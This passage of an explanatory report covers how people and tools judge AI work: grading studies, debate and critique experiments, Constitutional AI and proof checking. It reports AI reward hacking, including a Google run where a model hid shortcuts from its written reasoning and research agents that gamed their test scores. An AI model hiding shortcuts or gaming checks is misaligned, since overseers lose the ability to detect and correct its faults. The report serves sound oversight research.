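Epoch's second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score similarly on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

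These results are good evidence that people who know a job can still find faults in the strongest models' attempts at it. They don't show how many faults the graders missed, because there was no independent list of faults to check against. The study also doesn't test whether training on such grades would teach a model to hide its faults. To test this, Epoch would have to train a model on its graders' scores and then give other specialists much more time to look for errors the graders missed.

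The tasks were also ones that Epoch's staff already do. If a model produced research that nobody at Epoch could have done, the graders could still check its settings and arithmetic, but they would have no work of their own to compare it with.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a judge more to examine than the answer alone. Training can make this evidence less reliable. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

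According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

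The 61% figure measures how often words associated with shortcuts appeared, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. On the same rough calculation, the number of shortcuts it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80.

No person read the reasoning and marked it down, so this was not human feedback, and the small run did not contribute to any released model. It still shows that penalising the visible sign of a fault can make that sign less common without reducing the fault itself. In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

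The same could happen if human judges read a model's reasoning and lower its score whenever it admits to a shortcut. Even if they judge each case accurately, the model could learn to leave out the admission, especially if the judges can't detect the shortcut any other way. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows that policy can still read the reasoning to find problems, then change the tasks or how answers earn rewards.

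### Does the gap widen?

Better models could make judging easier by making fewer mistakes and explaining their work more clearly. But people also give them longer tasks, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps produces far more material to check than a single answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing such agents also makes people worse at overseeing them.

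One reason is fatigue. When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user gets used to clicking "approve", and people who do this all day stop looking closely. Another is that skills fade without practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. If Epoch's staff stop making basic charts because a model does it well enough, as has partly happened, they may eventually get slower at noticing a bad one.

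Expertise only partly protects people from misjudging AI work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also relied too much on AI just outside their own field, for instance when a skilled programmer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Careless approvals can then become training data, which rewards the model for work that people failed to check.

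Their paper argues for a position using a wide range of research, including studies of older automation and people's own reports. It supports the claim that overseers get tired and lose practice, but it doesn't measure whether they miss more errors as models improve. Researchers could test this by giving the same specialists work from several generations of a model, in which a slower, more thorough review had already found errors. They could vary the time allowed and whether the work was in each specialist's field, then count the missed errors. If specialists with an hour missed no more errors in the newest model's work than in the oldest's, the gap would not be widening for that kind of work, at least for a developer willing to pay for the hour.

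## What can extend human judgement, or replace it?

Even people who know a job well, such as Epoch AI's graders, may miss faults in a model's work. A developer can give them an AI assistant that looks for faults, or leave more of the judging to models and programs. Handing over more of the judging saves people's time, but a mistake in the few things they still decide then affects much more of the training.

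### Models that write critiques

One programming task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review answers, identified this flaw. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything else.

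OpenAI trained CriticGPT much as it had trained ChatGPT, except that annotators ranked critiques instead of answers (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). But an annotator who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has missed it. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. As on Dynabench, the contractors had to test their work against a live model, checking that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what was wrong with it. Annotators agreed more often about critiques when they could refer to a known bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

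For comparison, people from the pool that had trained ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, annotators who didn't know where each critique came from preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. People had already caught all of these mistakes once, so the test leaves out mistakes that people miss. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs, which were harder to spot, than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and partly because some didn't know the software libraries involved.

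CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did, both invented bugs and trivial complaints. A critique that lists ten problems is more likely to include the real one, but it takes longer to check. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model score + m × number of passages criticised

With a larger m, the selected critiques are longer, catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques missed fewer problems than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer false alarms than the model's own.

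The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they rated the answer substantially lower because of the problem. Without a critique, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% seems to cover only answers it had flagged, and reviewers may lower a rating because a critique sounds confident. But most of these answers weren't code, so CriticGPT was finding faults outside the area it was trained on.

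The critiques stopped helping on harder material. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running the code. Help from an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers had to generate many attempts to find wrong solutions that were hard to tell from right ones, but the critic wrote only one critique of each. A wrong answer picked from so many attempts may take a much longer search to expose. The study also didn't train a new ChatGPT on judgements made with CriticGPT's help, so it provides evidence of better reviews but not of a better model.

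### Judges who know less than the experts

An experienced programmer can usually confirm a bug once somebody points it out. To find out whether AI help would still work if nobody could check the answer, researchers test it on people who know less than the experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this design, known as "sandwiching", in which the model's ability lies between that of a weaker group and a stronger one. For example, people without medical training could use a chatbot to answer medical questions while researchers keep the doctors' answers hidden. If the assisted group does as well as the doctors, the same method might help doctors supervise a model that knows more than they do. Many studies simplify this by using an answer key instead of experts.

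Researchers have tested debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The three researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on hard questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, each debater wrote arguments of up to 150 words, and a program marked any quotation that matched the story's text. For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.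 The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories got 89% of such questions right, so debate nearly made up for not having read them.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several versions of each and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. In consultancy, this lowered the judges' accuracy, and people worry that training models on human approval will have the same effect. In debate, it raised their accuracy, because the side with the right answer gained more from it. This is the best evidence that pressure to persuade can favor the right answer when there is an opponent. But the researchers selected arguments from existing models and did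 not train models to win debates.

The judges in this experiment lacked information that a verified quotation can supply. Other judges may have the information but be unable to follow the reasoning, as with a difficult proof. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see a source text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

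Consultancy is also an easy method to beat. A judge who believes everything the consultant writes scores 50% if the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, but would score 90% if a model that is right 90% of the time could choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the models choose. Judges then believed a consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

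*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbot use resembles consultancy, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. It cites research with human judges in which many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point out that evidence if it can find it.

An opponent can't always find the flaw in a false argument. If a debater supports a false conclusion with a thousand-step calculation, the other debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. The judge then has no reason to believe the honest side. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of when debate still works against such arguments, and another study of how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between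 model and overseer. The theory of debate offers guarantees only for debaters that have trained on the judge's verdicts until they stop improving, and neither of the 2024 experiments trained its debaters that way.

### Principles instead of verdicts

In critique and debate, a person can still give each verdict. In Constitutional AI, a model gives many of the verdicts instead, applying principles that people write. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) to train a harmless assistant without asking annotators which answers were harmful.

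The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to identify what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite the answer without the harm. The new answer was that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The model repeated these two steps up to four times for each request, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

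In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. Another model read the request, both answers and one of the principles, then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was better by that principle. The researchers used its probabilities as the label. If it gave answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the reward model's loss for that pair was

−0.8 × log P(A preferred) − 0.2 × log P(B preferred)

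so a hesitant judgement had less influence than a confident one. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The reward model also trained on 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, which people had made, and reinforcement learning then worked much as it had for InstructGPT.

Annotators judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human comparisons with a similar level of helpfulness. It also usually explained its objections instead of just refusing, which Anthropic's earlier assistant had often failed to do. Annotators in the final test were told to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers, which may explain part of this advantage. With too much training, the model also showed a form of over-optimisation, adding stock reassurances to its answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

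People still chose the principles, the requests and the instructions for the final test, and they supplied all the comparisons about helpfulness. The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. The model applied each of the 16 principles to about 11,400 comparisons about harm on average, so careful wording matters more than any one annotator's judgement did. The method's main weakness is that a model has to interpret words like "harmful" in each case. Human annotators interpret such words differently from one another, so some of their errors cancel out, but a model tends to repeat the same error, which a reward model can then learn very well.

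In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. In the announcement, the company said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers, but did not say how much of Claude's feedback comes from people and how much from models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the constitution's principles have replaced human annotators.

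### Models judging research

A model that judges without detailed principles needs something closer to taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

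When one expert initially gave a proposal the higher score, experts from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. But agreement was 68% among judgements that experts still felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that another expert would match the label 77% of the time.

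That estimate is rough because the other expert had often scored only one of the two proposals, so the researchers combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's result isn't far from chance, and it's hard to tell which models judge better.

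Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and resources. The labels also record only the experts' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model that matched the experts perfectly would therefore repeat their mistakes.

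### Research with a score

Models do much better when they can try an idea and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, such as sycophancy, deception and making up facts, in small open models. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

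For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

Going from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The researchers used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so a method had to improve the model's results on every test to score at all. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

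The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't see a result and try again. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150, so luck raised its score. The result is better evidence for the value of fast trial and error than for the quality of the agents' ideas. An agent that can test 150 ideas at half an hour each doesn't need to know beforehand which one is good. If each test took two weeks, it would need the kind of judgement that the models in TASTE lacked.

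People still decided which faults mattered and which tests measured them. The agents sometimes tried to exploit those tests. Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had simply resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents would not have addressed a fault that no test measured, and a model graded the answers in some of the tests.

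### Proofs and tests

Some work can be graded without human or model judgement. In mathematics, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks whether every step follows from the rules. Developers can use the result directly as a reward, for example 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, however confidently it is written. Software tests work similarly, but only a proof covers every case in its statement.

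In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, had computer-checkable proof code. Mathematicians would have to check the other 400 or so by reading them.

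A proof checker rejects a formal proof if a wrong sign breaks one of its steps, but if the wrong sign is in the statement, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Small conventions can have the same effect. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A mathematician who overlooks this can write a statement that looks like a famous problem but is much easier to prove.

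Someone who knows the field therefore has to compare the formal statement, including its definitions, with the original problem. This is still far less work than checking the proof, because a statement may be a few lines long and its proof hundreds of pages. It is also where people are most needed, since no program can determine what a mathematician meant to ask.

Software has the same problem. A program can pass every test and still not do what its user wanted, as the experiment with two easy tests showed. The larger limit is that most requests to chatbots can't be stated formally. A program can check whether an answer about paracetamol gives the right number of tablets, but not whether a worried parent will understand it.

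### What AI companies use

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors. The evidence on debate in this report fits that statement, because all of it comes from experiments and theory.

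Whether critique models are in use depends on whether uses outside training count. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* announced that the company was "beginning the work" of giving its annotators models like CriticGPT, but this doesn't establish that annotators went on to use them. OpenAI later trained a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code, and it now automatically reviews every proposed code change inside the company. The company favours fewer, more reliable warnings over catching every bug, since defences often fail because they are impractical. This critique model is in daily use, but it reviews the company's code and doesn't help annotators judge answers for training.

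Anthropic's use of a constitution to rank answers is also documented, and it replaces some human judgements in training. Whether it counts as scalable oversight depends partly on the definition, since a model can apply written principles to answers that people could easily have judged. The statement is therefore reasonable for debate and similar protocols, but too broad if it covers all AI help with judging.

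Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of AI output to overwhelm people well before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of a company's research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody on the team could explain a piece, work on it would stop until somebody could. The auditors would have to understand the work too, so the audits would need some of the same scarce specialists who already write rubrics and grade answers.
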